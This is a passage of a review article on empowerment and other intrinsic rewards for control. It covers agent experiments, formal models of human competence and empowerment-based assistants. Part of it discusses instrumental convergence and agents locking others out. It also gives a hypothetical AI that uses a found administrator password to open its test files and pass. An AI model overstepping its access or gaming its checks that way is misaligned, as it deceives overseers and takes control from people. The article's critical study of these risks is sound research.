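An agent that has found something controllable has little reason to leave it. The agenda calls this "camping on a toy" and gives the example of an agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings. Similarly, an agent that could change the pixels of a picture would tend to make what looks like noise, because random pictures are the most varied results it can reliably produce.

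The agent's measured control therefore depends heavily on how the researcher describes the state. A picture offers enormous control if every pixel counts, but most changes to the pixels count for nothing if the description records only whether the picture shows a face. The agenda proposes keeping only features that change slowly and respond to the agent's actions, but leaves the right design for a complex game as an open problem.

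The agenda also suggests that a better reward probably would not stop the camping, and proposes changing the environment instead. Each action would use energy, and as energy ran low the agent's movements would become weaker and less reliable. This would reduce the agent's empowerment, giving it a reason to look for food even though eating earned no reward. The agenda includes plans to test this with simulated predators and prey, and with toys as a temptation, but reports no results yet. If it works, the agent would learn to value feeding because it maintains control, which reverses the usual account of why animals value control.

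### Balancing a pendulum without a task reward

When an agent knows the equations that govern its world, it can calculate its options without a guessing network. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, do this for an agent that can give a physical system only weak pushes. They first calculate how the system would move if left alone. They then work out how much a small push at each moment would change its later position and speed. These sensitivities form a matrix, and for small pushes the matrix describes a channel whose capacity has a known formula:

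empowerment = maximum of ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where the σᵢ add up to P

Each ρᵢ measures how strongly the system responds in one independent direction, and is calculated from the singular values of the matrix. P is the total power available, and σᵢ is the share allocated to direction i. Suppose a system has two directions, with ρ₁ = 4 and ρ₂ = 1. If the total power is 1, the best split is 0.875 for the first direction and 0.125 for the second. If the total power is 0.5, the agent should put all of it into the first direction, which is more sensitive.

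Tiomkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that started out hanging straight down. The agent looked half a second ahead and always chose the action that would most increase its empowerment at the next moment. Its motor was limited to 1 newton metre, so it had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. It reached the upright position after about 13 seconds and then held it there with tiny corrections. With two related measures of control, the agent took about 10 seconds. The method also balanced a pendulum on a moving cart, and a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links.

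The agent ended up balancing the pendulum upright without being instructed to. An upright pendulum is so unstable that a slight push determines which way it falls, so a weak agent has the most influence over it in that position. Tiomkin and colleagues found that the map of empowerment looked much like the map of values that a reward for standing upright would produce, though they did not test their method against an agent trained on such a reward.

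Balancing a pendulum happens to suit this method because the goal is usually to keep the pendulum upright, where a slight push determines which way it falls. People want most unstable things, such as a tray of full glasses, kept well away from the point where a slight push could tip them over. The calculation also assumes small actions and known equations, although Tiomkin and colleagues expect that an agent could estimate the equations from data near its current state.

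### Control over objects in Atari games

Yuhang Song and colleagues' *Mega-Reward* (2020) rewarded agents for controlling things on the screen in Atari games. A learned model estimated which parts of the screen the agent's actions affected directly and which they affected indirectly, as when a player moves a bat to hit a ball that then breaks a brick. Including indirect control mattered because players can't directly affect most of what happens in these games.

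The agents learned without seeing the score, but Song and colleagues reported that they reached scores generally comparable to those of professional players and of a standard agent trained on the score. This was a striking result at the time for an intrinsic reward alone, although other agents trained on scores were already doing better. In the same year, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the usual human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

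The result also depended on the kind of game. Atari players mostly score by hitting, collecting or destroying things, so an agent that gains influence over objects will tend to score points. In a game where the player wins by leaving things alone, rewarding control could make the agent play worse.

### Measuring options from recorded experience

Most methods for large worlds estimate the agent's effects rather than its options, and they need the agent to try out its skills while it learns. In October 2026, Garg and colleagues set out to estimate the options using only recordings of an unknown agent's behavior. Such recordings show actions and results, but not which skill the agent was using or what it was trying to achieve.

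Their solution builds on the prediction errors described earlier. For each of 50 possible skills, a network learns where the agent is likely to be in the future if it uses that skill. For any possible future state x,

P(x | s, a, z) = (1 − γ) × [1 if s is x, otherwise 0] + γ × expected P(x | s′, z)

This has the same form as learning a value, with a reward of 1 − γ for being in state x. The recordings supply the step from s to s′ and the network's own forecast supplies the rest, so the recordings don't need to show the skill carried out from start to finish. At the same time, the method adjusts the skills to make their futures as different as possible, and it estimates empowerment from how well those futures can be told apart.

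Two skills whose paths never meet would count as entirely different even if they ended a millimetre apart. Garg and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the actions. This blurs the paths, so skills count as different only if they lead to clearly separate places. They also penalise actions that differ greatly from those in the recordings, because the network's forecasts are unreliable for such actions.

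The resulting maps look sensible. In a simulated maze, empowerment was highest at two junctions and low in dead ends. It collapsed at the entrances to teleporters that sent the agent to a random exit. The empowerment of a four-legged robot called an ant rose as it approached a ball and fell sharply when it kicked the ball away. A robot arm had less empowerment while it held a cube in the air than just after putting it down, because it had to keep its gripper closed to hold the cube.

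Nobody can calculate the true values in these worlds, so Garg and colleagues could only check whether the maps matched their expectations. They adapted four earlier estimators for comparison. One gave nearly every state the maximum score, one produced values with almost no upper limit, one failed in other ways, and the best found only the rough pattern. Three of the four estimated a somewhat different quantity, because they measured the effects of single recorded actions instead of skills.

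The new method also works only within a narrow range of settings. In one set of recordings, the ant nearly always dribbled the ball when the ball was nearby. When the penalty was ten times its usual size, every skill became dribbling, and the map showed a drop in empowerment exactly where the ball was.

### Using control to guide exploration

Garg and colleagues then used their empowerment estimates to help agents explore. They trained a network to predict the highest empowerment anywhere along the path that an action belonged to, and gave the agent a bonus for actions with high predictions. The agent could therefore pass through a good junction and still earn the bonus after leaving it, whereas simply adding each state's empowerment to the reward might have led it to stay there.

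The agents had to reach goals without any reward until they arrived. There were four tasks, with between 8 and 41 possible goals each:

| Task | Possible goals | Sets of recordings | Sets where the bonus helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Point in a maze with teleporters | 41 | 2 | 1 |
| Ant pushing a ball | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Arm moving a cube | 30 | 2 | 2 |

The table compares the agent with the bonus to contrastive reinforcement learning, the same agent without it. The bonus improved performance in five of the nine cases and made little difference in the other four. Adding the bonus to a reward for novelty also helped with the cube and in both mazes, so control seems to have contributed something that novelty did not.

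These results are encouraging, but the comparison slightly favours the bonus. Garg and colleagues tried three bonus strengths for each case and reported the best, while the agent without the bonus had no equivalent setting to tune. With the cube, the weakest bonus helped only a little. The bonus also faded to zero by the middle of training, because the agents did better that way. It was a temporary aid to finding the goal, much like a shaping reward, rather than something the agents kept seeking.

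*Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and uses empowerment only to choose actions. Best-of-N sampling, a technique familiar from language models, generates several candidates and picks the one with the highest score. In Kobayashi's version, a policy trained on the task reward proposes 256 actions. Two learned models predict the next state, one using the action and the other ignoring it. An action scores well if its expected result is much more likely under the model that uses the action. A result four times as likely gives a score of 0.64, and an equally likely one gives zero.

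Keeping empowerment out of the reward lets the agent change how much it explores from one moment to the next. If empowerment is part of the reward, the agent has to relearn its values before a change in empowerment's weight has any effect. Always picking the top score can lead to too much exploration, so Kobayashi adds a setting, α, that ranges from ignoring the scores to always picking the top one.

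In tests with 50 repetitions, ignoring the scores worked best for balancing a pole that started upright, where exploring could only do harm. Always taking the highest score worked best for moving a point to a goal from a random start. Three harder tasks, with eight repetitions each, involved simulated walking and running. The new method, which draws α at random for each episode, did best with a running "cheetah". With a two-legged walker, it came second to always taking the highest score, and with a four-legged robot, it did worse than ignoring the scores.

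It is unclear how much of this is due to control. The score covers only one step ahead and depends on accurate models. Kobayashi acknowledges that when the models are inaccurate, the agent may favour actions that increase its uncertainty, which would also help it improve them. This seems closer to curiosity than to control. All the alternatives he tested either used the same empowerment score or ignored it. Scoring the 256 actions by novelty or expected learning instead would show whether control was what helped.

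### When more options help with new tasks

Salge and colleagues conjectured that empowerment would be useful for a wide range of goals. Ji and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, prove part of this conjecture and show where it fails. They first describe empowerment geometrically. From any state, an agent can bring about a set of futures, each of which is a probability distribution over states. The centre of this set is the distribution whose greatest distance to any of these futures is smallest, with distance measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. That greatest distance is the radius of the set, and it equals the state's empowerment.

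In the earlier room with two reliable actions, the agent can reach either state with certainty. The centre gives each state a probability of ½, so both futures are log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit from it. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the same centre because the scores it moves towards equality are the futures' distances from that centre.

A state can have a large radius without being in the middle of a map. In one small grid world, a key at the top of a hallway opened several closed areas. The agent rewarded for options picked up the key and then went to the centre of the room, from which it could reach the most places. In another grid, where a door joined two halves, the choice of γ affected which places the agent was rewarded for reaching, because γ sets how far ahead it looks. With γ at 0.5, an average of one step ahead, empowerment was high at the door and in the middle of each half. With γ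 at 0.95, an average of 19 steps, the high values were around the door.

Ji and colleagues suppose that the agent learns its skills before it discovers what is rewarded. They also assume a finite number of states and random rewards that favour no state over another. The best skill will then earn, on average, at least about half the mutual information between skills and future states, measured with natural logarithms. Under these assumptions, an agent with many options is guaranteed some success at tasks it has never seen.

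But this is only a minimum, and more empowerment does not always mean better results. Ji and colleagues compare a state where an agent can reliably reach either of two places with one where it can aim at three but often misses. The first state has more empowerment, but the agent earns more on average from the second when rewards are random. In the gold-collecting experiment, most of the people whom the model described best also leaned toward having more options.

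The guarantee fails when some states matter more than others. An agent, like the robot with the notebook, may have great control over things that never affect its rewards. The guarantee also fails when positions vary continuously. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent can have any number of distinguishable skills whose results all lie within a tiny region. Its empowerment then has no upper limit, but if nearby positions bring similar rewards, choosing between the skills barely increases its reward.

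## Which artificial rewards match the human need to feel competent?

The rewards for options and for effects both concern what an agent can make happen. The human need for competence, as self-determination theory describes it, is broader. People can feel competent when they get a noise out of a new toy, play a familiar tune, pass an exam or notice that they have improved. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, took four meanings of "competence" that Deterding and colleagues had identified in the theory's main texts in 2024, and looked for a reward from reinforcement learning to match each one:

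- Effectance is noticing that one's action had a consequence, intended or not.
- Skill use is noticing a chance to use a skill, or noticing that one is using it.
- Task performance is noticing that one is doing well at something one set out to do, perhaps something that takes skill.
- Capacity growth is noticing that one's skills have become stronger or more numerous.

The list comes from a close reading of books by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, not from data on people, so it doesn't show that the mind has four separate signals. Deterding's preprint *Why Self-Determination Theory Needs Computational Modelling* listed four facets, but the journal version by Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) names "at least three" and leaves out skill use. The matches are still useful because a researcher who writes a formula must decide exactly when the reward arrives.

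### Effectance and the reward for impact

Robert White wrote in 1963 that people can feel effective without achieving anything they intended. A baby who knocks over a cup by accident can feel effective just from having made it fall. White also thought that people lose interest once a situation offers no new possibilities. The common questionnaires on competence largely leave out both ideas, since they measure whether people feel capable or did well, not whether their actions changed anything.

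Lintunen and colleagues match effectance to a reward for impact that Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, designed for exploring agents:

reward = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ÷ √N(s′)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers, or features, that a neural network computes from what the agent observes in state s. The top of the fraction is the distance between the features before and after an action. N(s′) is how many times the agent has been in the new state during the current episode, including this visit. If opening a door changes the features by a distance of 6, the agent earns 6 ÷ √1 = 6 on its first visit to the resulting state and 6 ÷ √4 = 3 on its fourth. Without the division, the agent could collect the full reward forever by opening and closing the same door.

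The features should cover only what the agent can affect. To learn such features, Raileanu and Rocktäschel train the network together with two others. One predicts the agent's action from the features before and after it, and the other predicts the later features from the earlier ones and the action. The position of a door helps predict the action, so it stays in the features. The pattern on a flickering screen helps with neither prediction and tends to drop out. The reward has no influence on this training. If it did, the agent could increase its reward by learning features that lie far apart, without changing anything in the world. In grid worlds with a new layout in every episode, RIDE was the only one of five methods that solved the hardest tasks.

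According to Lintunen and colleagues, RIDE rewards the agent only for changes that its own actions caused. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it compares the world before and after the action rather than with and without the action. If the wind opens a door that the agent could have opened, the features change by the same distance and the agent earns the same reward of 6. Ligneul's comparison of the actor and spectator models is closer to White's idea, since it measures what the agent's action adds.

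The formula also differs from White's theory in how it treats novelty. The count restarts with each episode, so a door can be as rewarding in the thousandth episode as in the first. Raileanu and Rocktäschel consider this an advantage, because an agent whose reward disappears has no reason to keep exploring. White says only that interest fades, but the formula gives a rate that psychologists could check. A child's interest in an effect should fall to half by the fourth time and to a third by the ninth, and if a day counts as an episode, it should return in full the next morning.

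### Skill use and the playroom agent

Ryan and Deci's 2017 definition of competence includes opportunities for the "exercise" of one's capacities. Lintunen and colleagues partly match this to methods for skill discovery. In variational intrinsic control, an agent favours the skills that give it the most control from its current state, which resembles noticing a good opportunity. DIAYN, which rewards recognisable skills, resembles noticing that one is using a skill.

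The second match is loose. A violinist already knows that she is playing the violin, and her enjoyment does not depend on how easily an observer could tell her playing from her other activities. DIAYN also chooses among its skills at random, so nothing in it corresponds to recognising a good moment to play.

An agent that Singh and colleagues built in 2004 shows more clearly how skills come into use, although Lintunen and colleagues place it under capacity growth. Its simulated playroom had a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks that turned music on and off. The agent had an eye, a hand and a marker, which it could move around the room. When its eye and hand were both on the ball, it could kick the ball towards the marker, and if the ball hit the bell, the bell rang.

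The researchers decided in advance that changes in light and sound would count as interesting. The first time one occurred, such as the light coming on, the agent began to learn a skill for bringing it about and a model for predicting it. Each occurrence then earned

reward = τ × (1 − prediction of the event)

where τ is a constant and the prediction is roughly a probability. With τ at 1, the light earns 1 point if the agent had no idea that it was coming and 0.1 points if the prediction was 0.9. The agent therefore flicked the switch repeatedly, which improved both the skill and the prediction. As the prediction improved, the reward shrank and the agent moved on to something else. It learned the simple events first and the complicated ones later.

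The monkey was the hardest toy, because it cried out only if the bell rang while music was playing in the dark. From scratch, this took 14 actions. The agent had to turn on the light to see which block was blue, press that block to start the music, turn the light off, find the ball, and kick it into the bell. The researchers then gave an extrinsic reward only for the monkey's cry. Averaged over 100 runs, an agent that also had the intrinsic reward learned the task much faster than one without it. The agent with the intrinsic reward already had most of the necessary skills and only needed to combine them.

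The agent kept using the light switch long after the switch had stopped being rewarding, because it needed the light for other things. The formula gives it no reward for exercising a mastered skill for its own sake, as people do when they play an old favourite on the piano. Deci and Ryan include exercising one's capacities in their definition, but they also write that the good feelings from overlearned mastery are not intrinsic satisfactions.

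The playroom reward is for surprise, so the agent would have earned the same amount if someone else had turned on the light. Singh and colleagues accept that surprise alone cannot explain why many kinds of exploring and handling objects are interesting.

### Task performance and the value of reaching a goal

Most questionnaire items on competence are about task performance, for example "I think I did pretty well at this activity." Lintunen and colleagues match it to agents that set their own goals. In RIG, a system that Nair and colleagues introduced in 2018, the agent compresses the images it sees into short lists of numbers. It then makes up a new list to serve as its goal and earns

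reward = −(distance from the present state to the goal)

The agent's reward is the negative of its distance to the goal, so it earns −5 at a distance of 5 and 0, the maximum, at the goal. It practises difficult goals only because it draws goals at random. If it could pick goals to maximise this reward, it would always pick the state it was already in. It would also earn the maximum if someone carried it to the goal.

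People do seem to learn from reaching a goal as well as from what the goal brings them. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, proposed that people learn from a mixture of the two:

reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × points

The goal signal is 1 if the person picked the best available option and 0 otherwise, and ω is its weight. The main rival explanation is range adaptation, in which people judge an outcome by where it falls between the worst and best outcomes in its setting.

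To separate the two, Molinaro and Collins had 50 people learn about two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. Some trials offered only two symbols from a set. On those trials, the first set's middle symbol appeared only with the 14-point symbol, so it was the right choice, while the second set's middle symbol appeared only with the 86-point symbol, so it was the wrong one. Both sets had the same range of points, so if range adaptation is right, people should value the two middle symbols equally.

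The mixture predicts that picking the middle symbol is worth more when the alternative is the 14-point symbol than when it is the 86-point one. If 50 points count as 0.5 and ω is 0.46, the average in this experiment, the choice is worth 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73 in the first case and 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27 in the second.

When the two middle symbols later appeared together, people chose the one from the first set 76% of the time and estimated its value at 55.7 points, compared with 38.9 for the other. Molinaro and Collins found the same pattern in a replication with 55 people and in a control experiment with another 50.

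They also applied the mixture to four earlier designs, for seven studies in all. Three of the four had data, from 935 people, and the mixture predicted their choices about as well as range adaptation or better, though a formal comparison slightly favoured range adaptation in a group of 60. For the fourth design they had only simulations. In the largest data set, with 800 people, participants chose a symbol that averaged 0.75 points over one that averaged 2.5 in 58% of trials. The poorer symbol had been the better one in its original pair, so people were evidently giving up points for something that had felt like success.

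These studies gave participants the goal of picking the best option on the screen, so we can learn little from the results about goals people set for themselves. A lucky guess also triggers the goal signal, although it doesn't show competence. And being right has brought people praise, marks and money since childhood, so its value could be learned rather than primary.

### Capacity growth and learning progress

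In self-determination theory, people's need for competence goes unmet if they cannot develop their skills. Yet Deterding and colleagues found that only one item across three widely used questionnaires was about learning anything new. The artificial reward that matches skill development is learning progress, the rate at which an agent's predictions or skills improve.

CURIOUS, a system that Colas and colleagues presented in 2019, uses learning progress to decide what a robot arm should practise with a set of cubes. The agent tests itself on each kind of goal and records how often it has succeeded lately. Its learning progress, LP, is the change in that success rate. The chance that it practises goals of kind i is

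p(i) = ε ÷ N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| ÷ (sum of all |LP|)

where N is the number of kinds and ε is the share of practice that the agent spreads evenly. With ε at 0.2 and some invented success rates, the agent would divide its time like this:

| Goal | Success before | Success now | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a point | 95% | 95% | 0 | 5% |
| Lift a cube that is out of reach | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |
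| Stack two cubes | 20% | 50% | 0.3 | 65% |
| Push a cube | 80% | 70% | −0.1 | 25% |

A reward for success would keep this agent moving its gripper to points it already reaches reliably, while a reward for difficulty would keep it trying to reach the cube that is out of range. Learning progress is zero on both tasks because practice doesn't change the agent's success rate on either.

The cube-pushing goal shows one way that learning progress differs from the human need to feel competent. The agent returns to pushing because it is getting worse at it, which is a sensible way to allocate practice. But people who notice that they are losing a skill would hardly feel more competent, so a model of the feeling would have to count the loss as negative. Learning progress also measures how strong skills are, not how many there are, and CURIOUS needed its goals divided into kinds by hand. When the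 agent has made only a few attempts, a run of luck also looks like progress.

Some evidence suggests that learning progress matters to people. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites experiments by Ten and colleagues (2021) and Poli and colleagues (2022) in which people preferred tasks at which their performance improved, and a 2025 study with similar results in four-year-olds. But people who are improving can also expect more success later, so the preference doesn't show that they value progress for itself.

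Gershman also describes experiments by Chu and Schulz (2023) with children aged four and five. When an adult told the children to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach. When the adult suggested making a game of it, they tended to jump for a higher one. In another experiment, all the children walked straight to a box of stickers if they had been told to get them, but most followed a spiral on the floor if they were playing. Gershman thinks children choose such goals because they learn from the results how good they are at jumping or following a line. That may be right for jumping, although children also find jumping fun.

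More recent artificial agents choose not only goals but whole environments to learn in. OMNI-EPIC, from 2024, generates tasks meant to be new, interesting and solvable at the agent's present level. Other systems select environments by how far the agent falls short of an estimated best performance. This gap measures how much the agent could improve, not how much it is improving. It can be large even when the agent learns nothing, as may happen when a beginner at chess plays a grandmaster.

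### Choosing goals by expected prediction error

Gershman's own proposal concerns where goals come from. He calls it a subjective function, meaning a rule for choosing goals that depends on the agent's own state. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching whatever goal it has chosen. It chooses by adding up the reward prediction errors it can expect along the way, with later ones counting for less. Most of the terms in this sum cancel, which leaves

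expected prediction error = true value of pursuing the goal − the agent's estimate of that value

A goal's score is its true value minus the agent's estimate of that value. A mastered goal might have a true value and an estimate of 0.8, and an impossible goal has 0 for both, so neither attracts the agent. A goal worth 0.5 that the agent values at 0.2 scores 0.3. A goal worth 0.2 that the agent values at 0.6 scores −0.4, so the agent avoids it. CURIOUS, by contrast, ignores the sign of learning progress. The agent also can't raise its score by declaring every state rewarding, because it would then expect those rewards, and they would not exceed its estimates.

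Gershman suggests mixing this score with the ordinary value of the goal, because people also like doing things they already do well. If ordinary value has a weight of 0.2, the mastered goal scores 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.16 and the underrated one scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. This agent would learn a new piece while it was improving. Unlike the playroom agent, it would also have a reason to go back to a piece it already played well when it had nothing promising to learn.

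An agent that could calculate that its estimate was 0.3 too low would simply raise the estimate, so it needs some way to detect that a goal will turn out better than expected before it can calculate by how much. In 2025, Parker and Sheppard published an algorithm that learns to forecast the prediction error each action will bring, but it uses the forecasts to choose actions, not goals. Gershman says that his framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

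He cites a 2014 study by Rutledge and colleagues as evidence that people value positive prediction errors. In the study, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people felt from moment to moment. But the task was gambling, so the pleasant surprises came from luck. The study supports the idea that people enjoy doing better than they expected, but also suggests that this enjoyment is not specific to competence.

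### Credit, feeling and autonomy

None of these formulas separates skill from luck. In experiments by Stolz and colleagues, people won half the time whatever they did, but were prouder when they believed they had earned the win. A reward for reaching goals would be the same in both cases. One fix would be to reward the agent only for the difference its choices make. In a game where random play wins 50% of rounds, an agent that wins 60% would then receive an average reward of 0.1 per round instead of 0.6. To calculate this, the agent would need an estimate of its own control, like the one Sandbrink and colleagues had to train into their networks.

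The repaired reward would still leave out the feeling of competence. Ryan and Deci wrote in 2002 that competence is a felt sense of confidence and effectance, "not an attained skill or capability." People can improve without noticing, or feel they have improved when they haven't. A formula for the human need would therefore have to use believed success where CURIOUS uses measured success. Experimenters could test such a formula by giving people false feedback on their progress and seeing which tasks they then choose.

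Autonomy is also missing, and Deterding and colleagues left it out on purpose. Learning progress is the same number whether a child picked the task or a teacher assigned it, but Ryan and Deci say that feeling competent sustains intrinsic motivation when people take on a task willingly. If autonomy multiplies the reward for progress, a student who feels forced to do homework would get no satisfaction from it, however much the student learned. If autonomy adds a separate bonus, the student would still enjoy the progress. Ryan and Deci's wording fits multiplication better. The Paris experiments fit a separate bonus better, because people still preferred the free path when they had nothing left to learn and there was no progress to multiply.

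### How hard a task should people prefer?

Self-determination theory holds that people seek an optimal challenge, but its texts differ on how difficult that should be. In 1985, Deci and Ryan wrote that intrinsically motivated people prefer tasks with less than an even chance of success. By 2017, they thought people should succeed at the vast majority of what they attempt, with occasional harder challenges. Almost any result could fit one of these statements.

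Deterding and colleagues show that the answer depends on which facet of competence one has in mind. They compare two rules, where s(t) is the degree of success on attempt t:

satisfaction from performance = s(t)

satisfaction from growth = s(t) − s(t − 1)

Someone who follows the first rule should always pick the easiest task, while someone who follows the second should pick the hardest task that they can learn and drop it when another offers faster gains.

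A learning curve slightly simpler than theirs gives a definite switching point. Suppose each attempt closes a fifth of the gap between a person's present success rate and perfect success. On a hard task that starts at 0.1, the first three gains are 0.18, 0.144 and 0.115, which bring success to 0.54. The next gain would be 0.092, while the first gain on a fresh task that starts at 0.5 would be 0.10. The person should therefore switch then, although they still fail nearly half the time at the hard task. An experiment could easily disprove this prediction, which the verbal theory could not have produced.

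The evidence is split between the two rules. People report feeling more competent when tasks are easier, which the first rule predicts. But people also choose very hard video games, keep playing even though their characters die repeatedly, and say that the learning is part of the attraction. Deterding and colleagues suggest that questionnaires capture performance while free choices reflect growth. They acknowledge that the two groups of studies also used different tasks, which could explain the conflict.

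A single experiment could settle this by asking people after every attempt how well they had done, how much they had improved and how competent they felt, and then letting them choose the next task. If how well they thought they had done predicted how competent they felt, while how much they thought they had improved predicted their choices, "competence" would name at least two rewards. Lintunen and colleagues raise the same possibility based on the formulas. They find that learning progress can represent parts of skill use, task performance and capacity growth, but they find no clear way to equate it with effectance. The experiment could also test effectance by including a toy that makes a new noise with every press but takes no skill and offers nothing to get better at, since neither of Deterding's rules gives people a reason to choose it.

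## What happens to other people when an agent seeks control?

The rewards for control described so far involve one agent and its surroundings. Other people are part of those surroundings, and the formula for empowerment treats them like any other part. For an agent A that shares its world with an agent B,

empowerment of A = max over p(a) of I(A's action; S′ | s, B's policy)

The formula for A's empowerment includes B's policy because B's behavior affects how reliably A's actions work. It leaves out B's empowerment, so A loses nothing when B can do less.

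### Two agents and one door

Suppose A and B share a room with a dimmer switch that has eight levels. Every minute, each picks a level without knowing what the other will pick, and they are equally likely to touch the switch last. The light ends up at A's level 56% of the time, including the times when B picks the same level. Each agent has an empowerment of 0.78 bits.

Now suppose B steps outside and A has the key to the door. If A locks it, A's empowerment rises to 3 bits and B's falls to zero. An agent rewarded for its own empowerment will lock the door, even for a gain of a hundredth of a bit. This requires no hostility towards B, since the agent would also lock out an animal that interfered with the switch.

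A could also get its 3 bits by leaving the door open and persuading B to set whatever level A asks for. Jacob Cannell notes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that an agent exercises much of its control over the future through other agents.

### Control as a reward and control as a means

An agent with no reward for control might lock the same door. Suppose A gets 10 points if the light is at level 3 at noon, and nothing otherwise. It can expect 5.6 points with the door open and 10 with it locked, so locking it is worth 4.4 points. The same would be true if the target were any other level. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as money, access and freedom from interference. Steve Omohundro applied an early version of the idea to AI in 2008.

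After noon, the agent with the task has its points and no further use for the lock, so it will open the door if keeping it shut has any downside. The agent rewarded for control still gets 3 bits a minute with the door locked and 0.78 with it open. Finishing a task doesn't change its reward, so it has no reason to unlock the door.

Even so, an agent that keeps the door locked after noon may not have a reward for control. It may expect another task or be unsure that the first one succeeded. It may also have learned to value locked doors because they led to points in training, as the tone before the boxes did.

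The same caution applies to AI systems that seek access they are not supposed to have. Suppose a system trained on programming tasks finds an administrator's password and uses it to open the files that will test its work. A reward for passing is enough to explain this, because the files help it pass. There would be better evidence that the system finds control itself rewarding if it gave something up for access that could not help with any present or future task, especially if it kept doing so after many trials without benefit. The developer can also look up what the training rewarded, which nobody can do for a brain.

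No leading developer appears to have said publicly that it trains a frontier system on empowerment or a similar measure of control. Developers rarely publish their rewards in full, so this is weak evidence that none does. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, write that people mostly set the goals of the AI agents they operate today, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go. An agent given such a goal can still seek control as a means of achieving it.

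The locked door affects B in the same way whether the agent locked it because it is rewarded for control or because its task requires it. Whoever has to fix the problem needs to know the reason, because removing a reward for control would not stop an agent that needs the door locked for its task.

### Rewarding an AI for people's control

Cannell proposes keeping empowerment as the reward but measuring another agent's empowerment instead of the agent's own. If A were rewarded for B's empowerment, A would leave the switch alone and give B the key, and B would then have 3 bits of empowerment.

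Cannell argues that such an AI would not need a detailed model of human values. Values are complicated and change over time, so errors in a model of them grow. But more health, money and knowledge would help with almost anything a person might want later. He claims that for a patient enough agent, a plan that maximises its power is nearly the same as one that maximises what it values. This is plausible for the early part of a long plan. Two people may save in the same way for thirty years, after which one buys a boat and the other endows a school. An assistant could not tell from a measure of power which of these to help each person do.

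Cannell also warns that an AI that wanted to empower people would at first look like one seeking power for its own sake, because it would gather resources and influence for itself so that it could help them more. He suggests telling the two apart by testing them in simulated worlds and examining their internal workings.

Researchers had already tested a modest version of the idea. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, gave an assistant the reward

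reward = ordinary reward + c × empowerment of the person

where the ordinary reward covers matters such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the person's empowerment counts. In their first experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. With the person trapped in the centre, 100 trials gave these results:

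| What the assistant did | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal with every cell as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raised the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals sometimes put a block on top of the person's real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue. The empowering assistant was slower but did not make this mistake. Inference worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and correct.

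The second experiment involved 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained only on the game's reward and 50 with one that also had the empowerment bonus, without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second, which had learned to slow and steady the craft without being instructed to.

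Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version for more complex settings, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Their assistant maximises the mutual information between what the person does now and what happens later, given how the person actually behaves, so it rewards effects rather than options, as distinguished earlier. They also prove that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, this quantity guarantees the person a minimum average reward. Like the guarantee that Ji and colleagues proved for an agent's own empowerment, this one assumes that every state is equally likely to matter.

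### When people do not want more options

A voucher for any one of eight meals gives its owner 3 bits of empowerment until they use it, and none afterwards. An assistant rewarded only for the owner's empowerment would therefore try to stop them from using it. Charlie Steiner made this objection to Cannell's essay, writing that such an AI would have people accumulate resources and never spend them.

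Du and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go anywhere, unlike one on the ground. Cannell replies that hovering is best only for a copilot that looks a few seconds ahead. If the fuel could run out and the pilot had years of life after the mission, landing safely would preserve far more options. Looking further ahead works for the lander but makes the voucher problem worse, since it gives an assistant more reason to save. Another reader of the essay concluded that no fixed horizon would work.

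This is why Cannell put "almost" in his title. He would use learned human values for the near future and empowerment for the distant future, perhaps with a discount rate matched to the person's own. This fix seems sensible, but it brings back some of the value modelling that the proposal was meant to avoid.

People also give up options on purpose when they retire, make promises, or put gates at the top of the stairs. A commenter, JenniferRM, raised the hardest case in the discussion of Cannell's essay. She asked what the AI would do if she decided after 500 years that she had lived long enough. Cannell accepts that it would try to prevent her death and thinks it should, because most people who want to die would prefer relief from their suffering. JenniferRM answered that an AI that objects to zero empowerment will also object to slightly less than the maximum. Cannell's argument about suffering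 does not cover someone who calmly wants to retire.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Most research on assistance assumes one assistant and one person. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. In their simulated grids, the user and the bystander each had to reach a goal, and in some grids they had to collect a key first. Each was rewarded separately and both could stand on the same goal square, so they were not competing. The assistant was rewarded for the user's empowerment and did not know what either person wanted.

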